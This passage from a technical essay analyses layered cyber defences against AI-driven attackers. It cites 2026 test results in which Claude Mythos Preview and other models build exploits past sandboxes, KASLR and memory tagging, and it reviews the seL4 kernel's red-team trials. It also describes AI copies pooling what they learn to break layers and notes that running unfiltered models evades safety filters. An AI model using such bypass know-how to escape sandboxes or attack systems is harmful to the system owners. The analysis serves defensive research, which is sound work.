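Under this formula, the defender needs about 22 layers to bring the chance of a breach back under 5 percent, which still supports the claim that a moderate number of layers can hold off a huge number of attackers. But the three improvements no longer have the same effect. In the 15-layer example, doubling the number of layers cuts the chance of a breach to 0.02 percent, while doubling either the detection rate or the number of attempts needed per layer cuts it only to about 1 percent. If attackers need only ten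 attempts per layer, the defender needs about 39 layers.

The delay model assumes that every layer takes exactly the same time. If the times instead vary at random around their average (following an exponential distribution), the attacker gets past each layer unnoticed with probability 1/(1 + λτ). With ten layers and λτ = 1, this raises the chance of escape from 0.005 to 0.1 percent.

Lohn also assumes that attackers do not share what they learn, because defenders might listen in and fix the broken layers. This is plausible for rival criminal gangs, but less so for copies of one AI system under one operator. If the copies pool their findings, a layer that one has worked out is open to all of them. This is the situation in the 2019 rule, where attackers share broken layers and the number of layers needed grows in proportion to the number of attackers. But Lohn also ignores a benefit to the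 defender, since a forced password change after one detection locks out every other attacker who had found the same password.

### Detection, removal and repair

A constant detection rate per hour suits a defence in which people check logs at intervals, because an attacker who spends less time inside is less likely to be there when somebody looks. Many automated defences instead check each action, such as a login or a file transfer. If an attack takes 500 actions and each has the same chance of setting off an alarm, doing them ten times faster does not reduce the chance of detection. The model of learning attackers counts detection per action. A defence that checks every action is therefore much harder for a fast attacker to evade than periodic inspection.

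Checking every action helps only if someone can respond to the alerts. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) also multiplies the chances that independent layers miss an attack, but it limits how many alerts human analysts can review in a given time. If analysts can review 100 alerts an hour and a fast attacker sets off 1,000, at least nine in ten go unread. The effective detection rate then falls as the attacker gets faster, even though every sensor works.

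The formula e^(−λτn) also assumes that the attack ends the moment the defender notices it. Suppose instead that the defender needs five hours to respond, with ten layers that each take an attacker an hour and one detection per hour on average. The defender must now notice the attacker in the first five hours, and the chance of escape rises from 0.005 to 0.7 percent. An attacker who is ten times faster finishes in an hour and always succeeds, even if an alarm goes off at the first layer. The defender would need more than 50 layers before detection could make any difference, and 150 to restore the original protection. The timing rule for guards applies here too, and it means a relative speedup helps the attacker even more than the table suggests.

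In the model of learning attackers, the defender uses the logs after every detection to identify the layers the attacker had broken, and fixes them all before the next attempt. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, examine what such an assumption requires for AI systems that face malicious prompts and similar attacks. They prove that testing and repair will eventually cover every attack on a finite list if each remaining attack has at least some minimum chance of discovery in every round, each discovery leads to a working repair, and later updates do not undo earlier repairs. With 100,000 possible attacks and a 5 percent chance of finding each one per round, their bound guarantees a 95 percent chance of complete coverage after 291 rounds. As in Lohn's equations, a huge number of attacks adds only a modest amount of work.

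The conditions are hard to meet, however. Majumdar and Chavan point out that a detector may correctly identify a failure when no effective patch is available. And if the list of possible attacks keeps growing, the defender may eventually cover each one yet always have at least one uncovered, which is enough for a persistent attacker. Their numerical experiments also show that faster repair can shorten a compromise without making it any less likely, which helps against a thief who needs days to copy files but does little against one who needs minutes.

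Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, studied more than 4,400 flaws in 260 open-source projects between 2016 and 2024. Very long patching times were far more common than an exponential distribution would predict, and Lohn's constant detection rate implies such a distribution. The data cover patching, not intruder detection, but they give a reason to distrust any model in which the defender's delays cluster around a typical value.

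AI can make the backlog worse even when defenders use it. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) simulates a network of 260 systems in which AI speeds up the discovery of flaws while repair teams keep a fixed capacity. Once new findings exceed that capacity, unrepaired flaws pile up, and each one makes it easier for an attack to spread. In a network with a few highly connected hubs and discovery eight times faster than normal, doubling the repair capacity left a risk score of 0.66, while weakening the connections between systems by 60 percent left a score of 0.83. This result counts against the abstract's claim that separating systems can work better than faster repair in that kind of network. The simulation's parameters are assumptions, so the ranking could change in a real organisation.

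### Other models of an equal speedup

*How Does the Offense Defense Balance Scale* (2019) had already argued that technology can shift the balance between attack and defence just by scaling up both. Two later models apply this to AI and software flaws, and their results are more pessimistic than Lohn's. Neither model includes layers of defence. Both treat a flaw as open to attack until somebody patches it, and estimate how many exploits (successful uses of a flaw) happen before then.

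Yun and colleagues treat unpatched flaws as a queue. Flaws arrive, and each leaves when a defender patches it or an attacker exploits it. In their example, attackers achieve 2.06 exploits per unit of time. If flaws arrive, attackers work and defenders patch four times as fast, the average number of open flaws stays the same, but exploits quadruple to 8.24. If patching alone stays at its old speed, exploits rise to 13.23. These figures are somewhat too low by the model's own logic. Originally, five flaws arrive per unit of time and defenders can patch at most 2.5, so attackers must exploit at least the other 2.5. The same reasoning gives at least 17.5 when patching does not speed up, so slow patching adds even more exploits than the example's figures show.

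The fourfold increase under an equal speedup is the same effect as in Lohn's equations, where more attempts fit into the same period. In his equations, an extra layer or two can offset the increase because every attempt must get through many layers. In a queue where a single exploit counts as a loss, nothing offsets it, so an organisation that relies on patching alone would suffer more breaches per year even if it sped up as much as its attackers.

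*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models each flaw as attracting a growing crowd of attackers, who exploit it and move on. The expected number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the crowd grows more slowly than defenders discover flaws and more slowly than they work through the patching queue. In the starting case, the crowd grows at a rate of 0.15, discovery runs at 0.25 and patching at an effective 0.20, and the average flaw suffers 34 exploits. Doubling the capabilities of both sides raises patching to 1.20 but discovery only to 0.50, while the crowd's growth rises to 0.55. The crowd then grows faster than defenders discover flaws. Most flaws still suffer few exploits, but the rare ones that stay undiscovered for a long time suffer so many that the expected number is unbounded.

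This result depends on which rates double. Cosandal and colleagues deliberately hold fixed the rate at which new flaws arrive and the speed at which each attacker exploits a flaw and leaves. The crowd's growth rate is the rate at which attackers attract others minus the rate at which they leave, so doubling only the first more than triples the growth rate. If attackers also exploit and leave twice as fast, the same formula gives about seven exploits per flaw, fewer than before any rate doubled. If every rate in the model doubles, the average stays at 34 and the exploits happen sooner.

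## Software protections tested against Claude Mythos Preview

Lohn's equations need a failure rate for each layer. In the spring of 2026, tests of AI models against browsers and operating systems produced some rough failure rates for software protections. Most of the tests used Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7 and released to only about fifty organisations, including vendors of critical software. One browser protection stopped the best public models almost every time but stopped Mythos Preview less than half the time, so a layer's failure rate depends on the attacker.

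### What the protections do

Most of the tests concern memory corruption. A program written in a language such as C or C++ handles memory by address, and a mistake can let it write past the end of the space it has set aside. An attacker who finds such a flaw can send input that overwrites neighbouring data, and can sometimes take control of the program. The attack code that does this is called an *exploit*. Several protections often make building an exploit much harder than finding the flaw.

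*Random memory layout* puts a program's code and data at different addresses each time it starts. An attacker who can overwrite memory still does not know where anything useful is, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program. KASLR (kernel address space layout randomisation) does the same for the kernel, the most privileged part of an operating system. Random layout is partly a hard barrier and partly friction. If nothing leaks and one crash ends the attack, extra labour does not help the attacker. But one leaked address can reveal where everything around it is, and an attacker with unlimited guesses will eventually get one right. A *stack canary* also relies on a secret, a hidden value placed next to a function's return address. The program halts if that value has changed.

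*Non-executable memory*, often written W^X, lets a program write to a region of memory or run it as code, but not both. It is a hard barrier only against running code that the attacker has sent in as data. Attackers get around it by running the program's existing instructions in a different order, or by changing only data, such as the record of which user is the administrator.

A *process sandbox* limits the damage once an attacker controls part of a program. A browser runs the code from a web page in a separate process that cannot open files directly and must go through a more privileged process for such operations. The sandbox is a hard barrier as long as the software enforcing it has no exploitable flaw. That software includes the operating system's kernel, and very few kernels have been mathematically proven correct. In practice, the attacker has to find at least one more flaw to escape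 the sandbox.

*Memory-safe languages* such as Rust and Java check memory accesses automatically, so ordinary code written in them cannot write outside its own memory. This is a hard barrier against memory corruption, except where programmers bypass the checks, as they must in code that communicates directly with hardware.

### Anthropic's tests in April 2026

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's own tests. For the main search, they put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and asked the model to find a vulnerability. They ran many copies in parallel and gave each a different file, starting with those the model had ranked most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then filtered the reports for real and important findings.

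The best-known result comes from a separate test on flaws that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, had found in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147. Mozilla fixed them in the next version. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to turn the flaws into exploits, the model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In a rerun, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and came close another 29 times.

This is strong evidence of the model's skill but little evidence of how well layered defences work against it. According to a footnote, the exploits attacked a test program that imitates the part of Firefox that handles web pages, without the browser's process sandbox or other defences. In a real browser, the attacker would still have been inside the sandbox.

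Another test used about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs random input to find flaws. Anthropic ran each model once on roughly 7,000 entry points and graded the worst crash it caused on a five-step scale. The best result for Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, was a single crash each at the third step. Mythos Preview reached the top step, full control over what the program executes next, on ten fully patched targets. That is a low success rate, but Google's service had already searched these programs extensively.

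The other results are individual cases. Carlini and colleagues state that all the exploits they discuss, except the Firefox ones, ran on fully hardened systems. In one case, the model combined four flaws into a browser attack that escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. According to the detailed account of the browser work, the model found and combined the first flaws in several browsers without assistance, and the researchers then worked with it to make the attacks more severe. One result was a web page that lets its owner write to the kernel of a visitor's machine.

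The Linux kernel held up better against attacks from outside. Mythos Preview found a number of flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to the kernel's defence in depth. The kernel did much worse against an attacker who already has an ordinary account on the machine. The model produced nearly a dozen exploits that combined two, three or four flaws to gain full control. In a test on flaws that were already public, it selected 40 from a list of 100 as exploitable, and more than half of its attempts succeeded.

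Carlini and colleagues do not explain why the two results differ so much. A likely reason is that a local user can make the kernel do far more, and observe far more of what it does, than a remote attacker who can only send it network packets. The remote attacker has few exchanges to work with, like Vinge's prisoner.

Mythos Preview found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that separates cloud customers who share a computer. The monitor was written in a memory-safe language, but the flaw was in a section that bypasses the language's checks, so the language did not prevent it. The flaw let a customer's virtual machine write outside its permitted area into the host's memory. Carlini and colleagues think it would be easy to use the flaw to crash the host, but the model could not turn it into a working exploit. They do not identify what prevented a takeover, and one failed attempt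 is weak evidence that nobody could build an exploit. Anthropic withheld the product's name because the flaw was still unpatched.

In another case, the layers were missing. The model found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used on servers, and wrote an exploit that gives anyone on the internet full control of a machine running a certain file-sharing service. FreeBSD does not randomise its kernel's location. It uses stack canaries, but its build settings add them only to functions that store text in a certain way, and the vulnerable function stored numbers. Carlini and colleagues admit that, from the source code alone, they might have thought the canaries made the flaw unexploitable. As at Y-12, the protection was weaker on the attacker's route than it looked in an assessment.

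Outsiders could check little of this at the time, because more than 99 percent of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic kept the details secret. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some documents so that it could later prove it had them in April, but these don't show whether the contents are correct. Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, that the public had seen a "highlight reel" from a private company judging its own model, and pointed out that nobody outside knew how often the model raised false alarms. The false alarm rate matters a lot to defenders who have to read the reports, but less for the exploits, because taking over a machine shows that an exploit works.

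Schneier and Lie also report that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper public models. This weakens the claim that Mythos Preview is unique, but it is not reassuring for defenders, because it means some of these skills were already widely available.

### Friction and hard barriers

Carlini and colleagues conclude that some layers of defence should be re-examined because they "make exploitation tedious, rather than impossible", and a model run at large scale gets through tedious steps quickly. They expect protections based mainly on friction to become considerably weaker. They write that hard barriers, such as KASLR and W^X, remain important.

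KASLR is a poor example of a protection that rules out an action, as the paper's own results show. In one of the Linux exploits, the model used one flaw to learn where the kernel was in memory and three more steps to take control. It also found a place where the kernel, by design, exposes one of its own addresses to ordinary programs, which defeats KASLR without any memory corruption. W^X is a better example because it does rule out an action, but the FreeBSD exploit didn't need that action because it reused instructions already in the kernel.

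In *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity*, a Cloud Security Alliance article, Borah (2026) repeats the distinction without the examples and asserts that real barriers "still hold". This is stronger than the original claim, and the bypasses of KASLR show that whether it is true depends on which protections count as real barriers.

KASLR and sandboxes fall between the two. They force the attacker to find another flaw. Suppose an attacker has a 20 percent chance of finding a flaw that allows writing to the kernel and, independently, a 20 percent chance of finding one that leaks the kernel's location. KASLR then cuts the attacker's success rate from 20 to 4 percent. If a better attacker finds each kind of flaw 80 percent of the time, KASLR only cuts the rate from 80 to 64 percent. The layer loses most of its value because flaws have become easy to find. More skilful attackers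 have the same effect in Lohn's blockade model.

### The same flaws with protections on and off

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of protections more directly, using 898 tasks built from real flaws that developers had already fixed. Of the tasks, 520 involve ordinary programs, 185 involve V8 (the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome) and 193 involve the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It then has two hours to use the flaw to run code with privileges it should not have, and to read a secret file as proof.

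With the protections off, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120. Wang and colleagues then reran each model on the tasks it had solved, with standard protections on. For ordinary programs, these were random memory layout and stack canaries. For V8, they were random memory layout and an internal memory sandbox, and for the kernel, they were KASLR and limits on which kernel functions an unprivileged program can reach. The table gives the number of tasks solved with the protections off and on.

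| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
| Four other models | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 38 → 0 |

The protections stopped every exploit by the four weakest models, 94 percent of GPT-5.4's and 71 percent of Mythos Preview's. The weaker models had probably solved mainly the easier tasks, in which case these percentages understate the difference between the models.

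The experiment probably makes the protections look somewhat better at blocking an attack than they are. Each model had one attempt per task, and nobody repeated the solved tasks with the protections still off. Some of the 157 successes might not have happened again even without the protections, so part of the drop may be due to chance. But in real use repeated crashes can alert someone, and the experiment leaves out this benefit to the defender by letting the model reset the target after a crash and try again. ExploitGym therefore tests these layers as part of a blockade strategy, not a delay strategy.

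An attacker needs persistence to get through friction, but extra time helped only the more skilled of the two models. When Wang and colleagues extended the limit to six hours, with protections off, Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes and 15 exploits, while Mythos Preview was still adding successful exploits well beyond two hours.

Mythos Preview read the secret file in 69 further tasks, and GPT-5.5 in 90, by using a different flaw from the one provided. Wang and colleagues do not count these as successes, but for a defender these results are just as bad, and they show the limits of reasoning about one flaw at a time.

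Safety filters on the attacker's model were another protection in these tests. Wang and colleagues normally ran GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's filters off. With the filters on, it made no progress towards an exploit in any task. Such filters can be a strong layer against people who depend on a company's model, but they do nothing against someone who runs an unfiltered model on their own machines.

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) state in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview trials itself. They write that all models received identical prompts, but according to Wang and colleagues, Mythos Preview had an extra instruction file. Only a Claude model judged whether Mythos Preview's exploits used the intended flaw. Human experts checked a sample of Claude's judgements and found that, of 28 exploits that used another flaw, it had wrongly accepted two. At that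 rate, the correct figure would be about five lower than 157, which would not change the overall result.

### A sandbox that stopped most models

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measured how far each model got with all of V8's standard protections on. For each of 41 known flaws, the models received the patch and had three runs of up to 300 steps. An automatic grader checked every stage without using an AI judge.

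The main obstacle was the V8 sandbox, which is separate from the browser's process sandbox. It confines the memory that holds a page's JavaScript objects, to keep an attacker who corrupts an object from reaching the rest of the process. Four public models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6) gained useful abilities inside the sandbox in 51 cases, counting each flaw once per model, but escaped in only two. Mythos Preview gained such abilities on 35 flaws, escaped on 21 and went on to run code of its choice on 18.

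In Lohn's terms, the sandbox's failure rate was about 4 percent against the public models and 60 percent against Mythos Preview. Three independent layers with these failure rates would let through about one in 17,000 attacks by the public models and more than one in five by Mythos Preview. An organisation that had tested its layers only against the public models would have greatly overestimated their protection against Mythos Preview.

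Cheng and colleagues compare running code inside V8 to taking over one browser tab. To control the computer, an attacker would still have to escape the process sandbox, a step ExploitBench does not test.

A run with Mythos Preview cost $204 on average, so three runs on each of 41 flaws cost about $25,000, or $1,400 for each flaw it exploited. Google offers $10,000 to the first person to submit a working exploit for such a flaw. A bounty is not the same as the cost of the work, but the comparison suggests that the model is already cheap compared with human experts.

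Friction had held back a reliable exploit for a V8 flaw from 2023, and the public exploits worked only some of the time. Lee had discussed a more reliable method with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, but they quickly dismissed it as too complex. According to Cheng and colleagues, Mythos Preview carried out that method without any public description of it. Reliability also helps an attacker avoid detection, because a failed attempt often crashes the program.

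### Memory tagging

Some newer processors check memory accesses in hardware. *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (2026) describes Arm's Memory Tagging Extension. The extension attaches a small tag to each block of memory and to each pointer (the address a program uses to reach that block). The processor compares the two tags on every access. If they differ, it raises a fault either immediately or when the program next enters the kernel.

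The tags have only four bits, so there are 16 possible values. An attacker who has to guess a tag will be right about one time in 16, and an attack that needs three correct guesses in a row will work about once in 4,096 attempts. *ARM MTE Performance in Practice (Extended Version)* (2026) therefore describes the protection as probabilistic. But a failed attempt can crash the program and leave a report that helps the developers find the flaw, so tagging also helps delay attackers. Speed alone does not defeat it, because it checks every access.

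Apple built its Memory Integrity Enforcement on this design. 9to5Mac's *Calif team details how Anthropic Mythos helped build a working macOS exploit* (2026) reports that Apple spent five years on it. Calif, a small security company, got past the protection on a Mac with Apple's M5 chip. One of its researchers found the flaws on April 25, 2026, and by May 1 the team had a working exploit that gives an ordinary user of the machine full control.

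Mythos Preview helped to find the two flaws and develop the exploit. According to Calif, the model found the flaws quickly because they belonged to known types, but getting past a new protection without human help was harder, and Calif's experts contributed there. The result is therefore evidence about a skilled team using a model, not a model alone. Comparing Apple's five years with Calif's five days is also misleading, because Apple was building a defence against a whole class of attacks and Calif needed only one that worked. According to Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge*, Apple fixed both flaws in macOS 26.6, and the protection still blocks many types of flaw.

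Tagging misses some attacks because it checks only whether the tags match. A program that sends out the old contents of its own memory passes the check, and one of Calif's two flaws was a leak of this kind.

On July 27, Calif challenged others to build their own exploit from the same two flaws. In *Calif MIE, Part I*, Suiche (2026) gave the task to an AI agent running on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download and that does not refuse security work. After five days, the agent could write to kernel memory and read small parts of it but had not gained full control.

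The kernel blocked the direct routes by keeping user privileges in memory that its own ordinary code cannot change and by signing important pointers so that an attacker cannot forge them. Random memory layout also blocked progress. The agent spent two days trying to get one address it needed, which leaked only on some restarts.

The agent wrote this account itself, and Suiche occasionally told it to change approach. It worked mainly on a virtual machine, where useful leaks are rarer than on a busy physical Mac, and its list of active protections does not include memory tagging. The failure is therefore weak evidence about Apple's full set of defences. The agent did abandon the two direct routes, but it could keep restarting its own test machine until the address leaked. On someone else's computer, each restart would have given the owner another chance to notice.

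## A helicopter run on a mathematically verified kernel

An attacker who takes over the kernel can escape any sandbox that the kernel enforces, and Mythos Preview found nearly a dozen ways to take over the Linux kernel. Between 2012 and 2017, the US military research agency DARPA ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which tried to make flying and ground vehicles harder to break into by rebuilding their software around mathematically verified components. The programme paid professional attackers to test the results. The central component was seL4, a kernel whose developers had proved that it keeps programs isolated from one another.

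### What the developers proved

A kernel has full control of the processor. It determines which program runs, which memory each program may use and which messages pass between programs. The Linux kernel has millions of lines of code, and a flaw in any of them can give an attacker control of the whole machine. seL4 is a *microkernel*, which contains only the functions that need full control of the processor. It has about 10,000 lines of code, and most other system software, such as device drivers, runs outside it as ordinary programs.

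*Formal verification* means proving that a program meets a specification, a precise statement in logic of what the program may do. Testing cannot establish this, because even a function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion per second would take 585 years. A proof covers every input at once, just as algebra shows that (a + b)² equals a² + 2ab + b² without trying any numbers.

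Many of the theorems have the form {P} C {Q}, which means if condition P holds before the code C runs, condition Q holds afterwards. He, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example from seL4 in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*. If the kernel's memory contains no dangling pointers (addresses of things that no longer exist), swapping two of its access tokens does not create any. If the kernel starts without dangling pointers and every operation preserves that condition, it still holds after any sequence of operations, however long or strange. A program called a proof assistant checks each step of the argument.

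The main theorem, finished in 2009, states that the C code never does anything its specification does not allow. This rules out the memory errors that most of the attacks on browsers and operating systems relied on. Later proofs extended the result to the compiled machine code on some processors.

Other proofs show that seL4 can isolate programs from each other. A program can use an object, such as a block of memory, only if it holds a token called a *capability* that names the object and the permitted uses. In *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe three results for suitably configured systems. No program can gain more rights than the system's access policy gives it, change data that the policy does not let it change (*integrity*), or learn another program's data without permission (*confidentiality*). The confidentiality proof does not cover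 some ways of leaking information.

### The red-team trials

The main account of the trials is *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017). The programme used a small quadcopter as a test bed for Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself but has room for two pilots. The attackers, known as the red team, had the complete source code and design documents but could not touch the vehicles. The programme assumed that the hardware worked correctly. DARPA concentrated on remote attacks because an attacker can use them against many vehicles at once.

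The red team first spent six weeks on the original vehicles and found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. It connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control of the quadcopter. Klein and colleagues report that in 2013 the team could have crashed the Little Bird or diverted it anywhere.

For the next trial, the builders rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in a language that prevents memory corruption. They also proved that the quadcopter would drop any message without valid credentials. The quadcopter did not yet run seL4. The red team had another six weeks to disrupt it by radio but could not break in.

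The next trial was harder, and it was the one that tested seL4. The vehicles now had a flight computer, which kept them stable, and a mission computer, which handled communications and the route. The builders included an ordinary Linux system on the quadcopter's mission computer to run a camera, because real vehicles contain old software that nobody will rewrite. seL4 confined Linux to its own partition, and Boeing set up the Little Bird in a similar way. The red team received administrator rights inside Linux from the start, as if an earlier attack had succeeded. In six weeks it failed to break in from outside, escape from the partition or disrupt the vehicles' operation. In one test it attacked from inside the quadcopter during a flight and destroyed the camera software, but the quadcopter kept flying.

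In February 2017 the Little Bird flew a route near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board. During the flight, rogue camera software and a virus from a maintenance worker's USB stick attacked the mission computer. According to Klein and colleagues, the attack compromised some subsystems, but the pilot never had to touch the controls.

These accounts come from people with a stake in the outcome. Fisher and Launchbury had managed the programme for DARPA, and Klein's team developed seL4. *The Fracture Project* (2017), the attackers' own summary from Draper Laboratory, credits the builders with "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack", but adds that vulnerabilities remained at the end. The builders had already removed many others exposed by earlier assessments and regular work with the attackers. Fisher and colleagues give a more favourable account, reporting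 no vulnerabilities in the rebuilt vehicles. Both accounts could be true if the remaining flaws did not allow a takeover or were in the ground vehicles, whose trials Fisher and colleagues do not describe.

### One strong layer among weak ones

Boeing's engineers, who were not verification specialists, did most of the work on the helicopter. In Klein and colleagues' simplified account, the engineers first ran all the old mission software in a virtual machine on top of seL4, which added no security by itself. They then split the software into several parts with narrow channels between them. Finally, they rewrote the most critical parts (communications, cryptography and mission management) as small programs that run directly on seL4. They left the camera and its Linux system unchanged, and the network software was ordinary C code.

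An attacker who controls the camera's Linux system can reach only the mission manager, which must check the data it receives because the attacker could falsify it. An attacker who takes over the network software can block or alter packets but would need the cryptographic key to forge a command. The virtual machine monitor does not have to be trusted either, because seL4 confines it together with its guest. On seL4, a flaw like the one Mythos Preview found in such a monitor would endanger only the attacker's own virtual machine.

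In Lohn's blockade model, ten independent layers that each fail 80 percent of the time let through about one attempt in nine. One hard barrier stops every attempt as long as its assumptions hold, even if every layer in front of it has failed. The red team's administrator rights were equivalent to a layer that always fails, and the vehicle still flew safely. The barrier did not protect the camera software, which was on the attacker's side of it.

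### Why the attacker's speed does not matter

The integrity theorem applies to every sequence of actions a confined program could take, however quickly it takes them. A program that tries a billion tricks a second is as confined as one that tries one a day. The defence also does not depend on detecting the attack, so detection and response times do not matter. Speed could still help an attacker flood the radio link with messages, but the designers had excluded such attacks from scope.

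The remaining risk is that an assumption is false, and this risk does not grow with the number of attempts in the usual way. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the barrier has a hole that any sufficiently skilled attacker would find. The chance of a breach is then 5 percent whether one such attacker tries or a thousand do. If each attempt instead had an independent 5 percent chance of success, a hundred attempts would almost certainly produce a breach. But any hole would exist in every vehicle of the same design, and an attacker who found it could use it on all of them.

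An experiment on compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code, gives some evidence that verified software holds up under persistent automated testing. Fisher and colleagues describe how John Regehr, a programming language researcher, used randomly generated programs to find 325 bugs in C compilers. One of the compilers was CompCert, which has a proof of correctness. Its bugs were in a part that the proof did not cover and in the model of the hardware. Six years of processor time turned up no case where the verified part translated a program wrongly. The tests were random, however, and a clever attacker would have gone straight to the proof's assumptions.

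### Where skill still matters

That attacker could find the assumptions listed in the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*. They include the correctness of about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on one type of processor, about 1,200 lines of code that run at start-up, and the hardware itself. The proof also assumes that devices able to write to memory without going through the kernel, such as disk controllers, do not misbehave. The list helps defenders too, since checking a few specific assumptions is far less work than checking thousands of lines of code.

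According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, no one has found a functional error in the kernel's verified code in more than 15 years. Over the same period, the developers found small defects in every class of unverified kernel code, which the proofs assume is correct. They also found defects in versions of seL4 that the proofs do not cover, such as the multicore version.

A proof can also be correct and prove the wrong thing. Draper Laboratory reported several weaknesses of this kind at the end of HACMS. One ground vehicle would crash into obstacles because its designers had used a poor model of how quickly it could slow down, so software that followed the model perfectly would still brake too late. On one aircraft, the red team got around the *geofence*, a safeguard meant to keep the vehicle inside a set area. Draper Laboratory also warns that people untrained in these tools may believe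 they have guarantees that the tools do not provide.

The red team's analysts had earlier found a replay attack, in which an attacker records a genuine message and resends it later. A replayed message has valid credentials, so a rule that drops messages without valid credentials does not stop it.

Stolen keys cause a similar problem. The quadcopter's builders proved that its motor controller would eventually act on any properly authenticated message that reached it, and this includes messages from a thief who has the operator's key. The geofence partly addressed this by overriding other commands when the vehicle was about to leave its area. In a demonstration at the end of the programme, it kept the Little Bird inside its zone despite malicious software from a disloyal maintenance worker. But the red team's geofence violation shows that this safeguard also depended on a correct specification.

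#### The processor flaws of 2018

In January 2018, less than a year after the Little Bird's flight, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of most modern processors. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions come next and runs them early. When the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but data it fetched can stay in a small, fast memory called the cache. A program can detect what is in the cache by timing its own memory accesses, and an attacker can use this to work out secrets belonging to other programs or to the kernel.

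seL4's confidentiality proof assumes that the model of the hardware includes every channel through which information can leak. The seL4 Foundation openly states that this is false, because the model leaves out timing. The developers had excluded timing leaks from the proof years before Spectre, so the theorem remained true. What changed was how much an attacker could learn through the gap.

The integrity proof does not need this assumption, and neither flaw lets a program change another's memory. But on a helicopter with a vulnerable processor, code in the camera's partition might steal the key that authenticates commands, and an accomplice on the ground could then use it to take control. The integrity theorem would still hold, because the code would have read another program's memory without changing it.

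seL4's developers have since worked on "time protection", which the blog microkerneldude describes as a systematic way to prevent timing leaks. It turns an assumption into something the kernel has to enforce, though only as far as the processor allows.

### The cost of proofs, and AI systems that write them

Lohn's defender could add more layers as needed. Hard barriers have taken much more work. According to Fisher and colleagues, designing and programming seL4 took two person-years, proving it correct took another 11, and developing the necessary tools and methods took nine more. The proof is about 480,000 lines long. A 2006 study estimated that there were fewer than 5,000 experts in such methods worldwide. Any change to the code can also require changes to the proof.

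HACMS avoided much of this cost by verifying only what the rest of the system depended on, but a company that needs a barrier in a new place still has to pay someone to prove that barrier correct. The verified kernel, seL4, was only slightly slower than a comparable unverified one, taking 227 processor cycles rather than 206 to pass a standard message between programs.

AI systems have started to do this work, which suits them because a proof assistant accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) used AI to prove properties of cryptographic code in real use and checked every result with a proof checker. A mistake by the AI wastes time, but a sound checker won't accept a proof of a false theorem.

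He and colleagues tested how many of seL4's existing theorems a machine could re-prove. An earlier attempt with specially trained models had proved 88 of 1,077. In their system, a small language model suggests one step at a time, and conventional tools repair or reject it. It proved up to 77.6 percent. The system had trained on human proofs from the same project, so an unfamiliar kernel would probably be harder. They also gave Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 a theorem whose human proof is a few lines long, and both failed to prove it.

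General-purpose models have since become more useful for this. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, wrote all the formal proofs for part of a compiler, while the researchers gave advice and reviewed the results. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) argues that general coding agents do better than systems built specially for proofs.

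The most ambitious example is *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026), which describes using Claude Code to verify xv6, a small Unix-like operating system used by students. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code, and the work took 102 days, including developing the method. The proof covers start-up code, assembly code and direct memory access by a disk controller, all of which seL4's proof assumes to be correct. But it does not show that data cannot leak from one program to another, and preventing such leaks is half the purpose of a barrier between partitions.

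The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for each line of code, compared with 48 for seL4. The ratio is a poor guide to effort, especially when a machine writes the proof, and microkerneldude had warned about such comparisons in general. Whenever Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed the kernel, an agent repaired the proofs within several hours. This answers much of the objection that verified software takes too much work to update.

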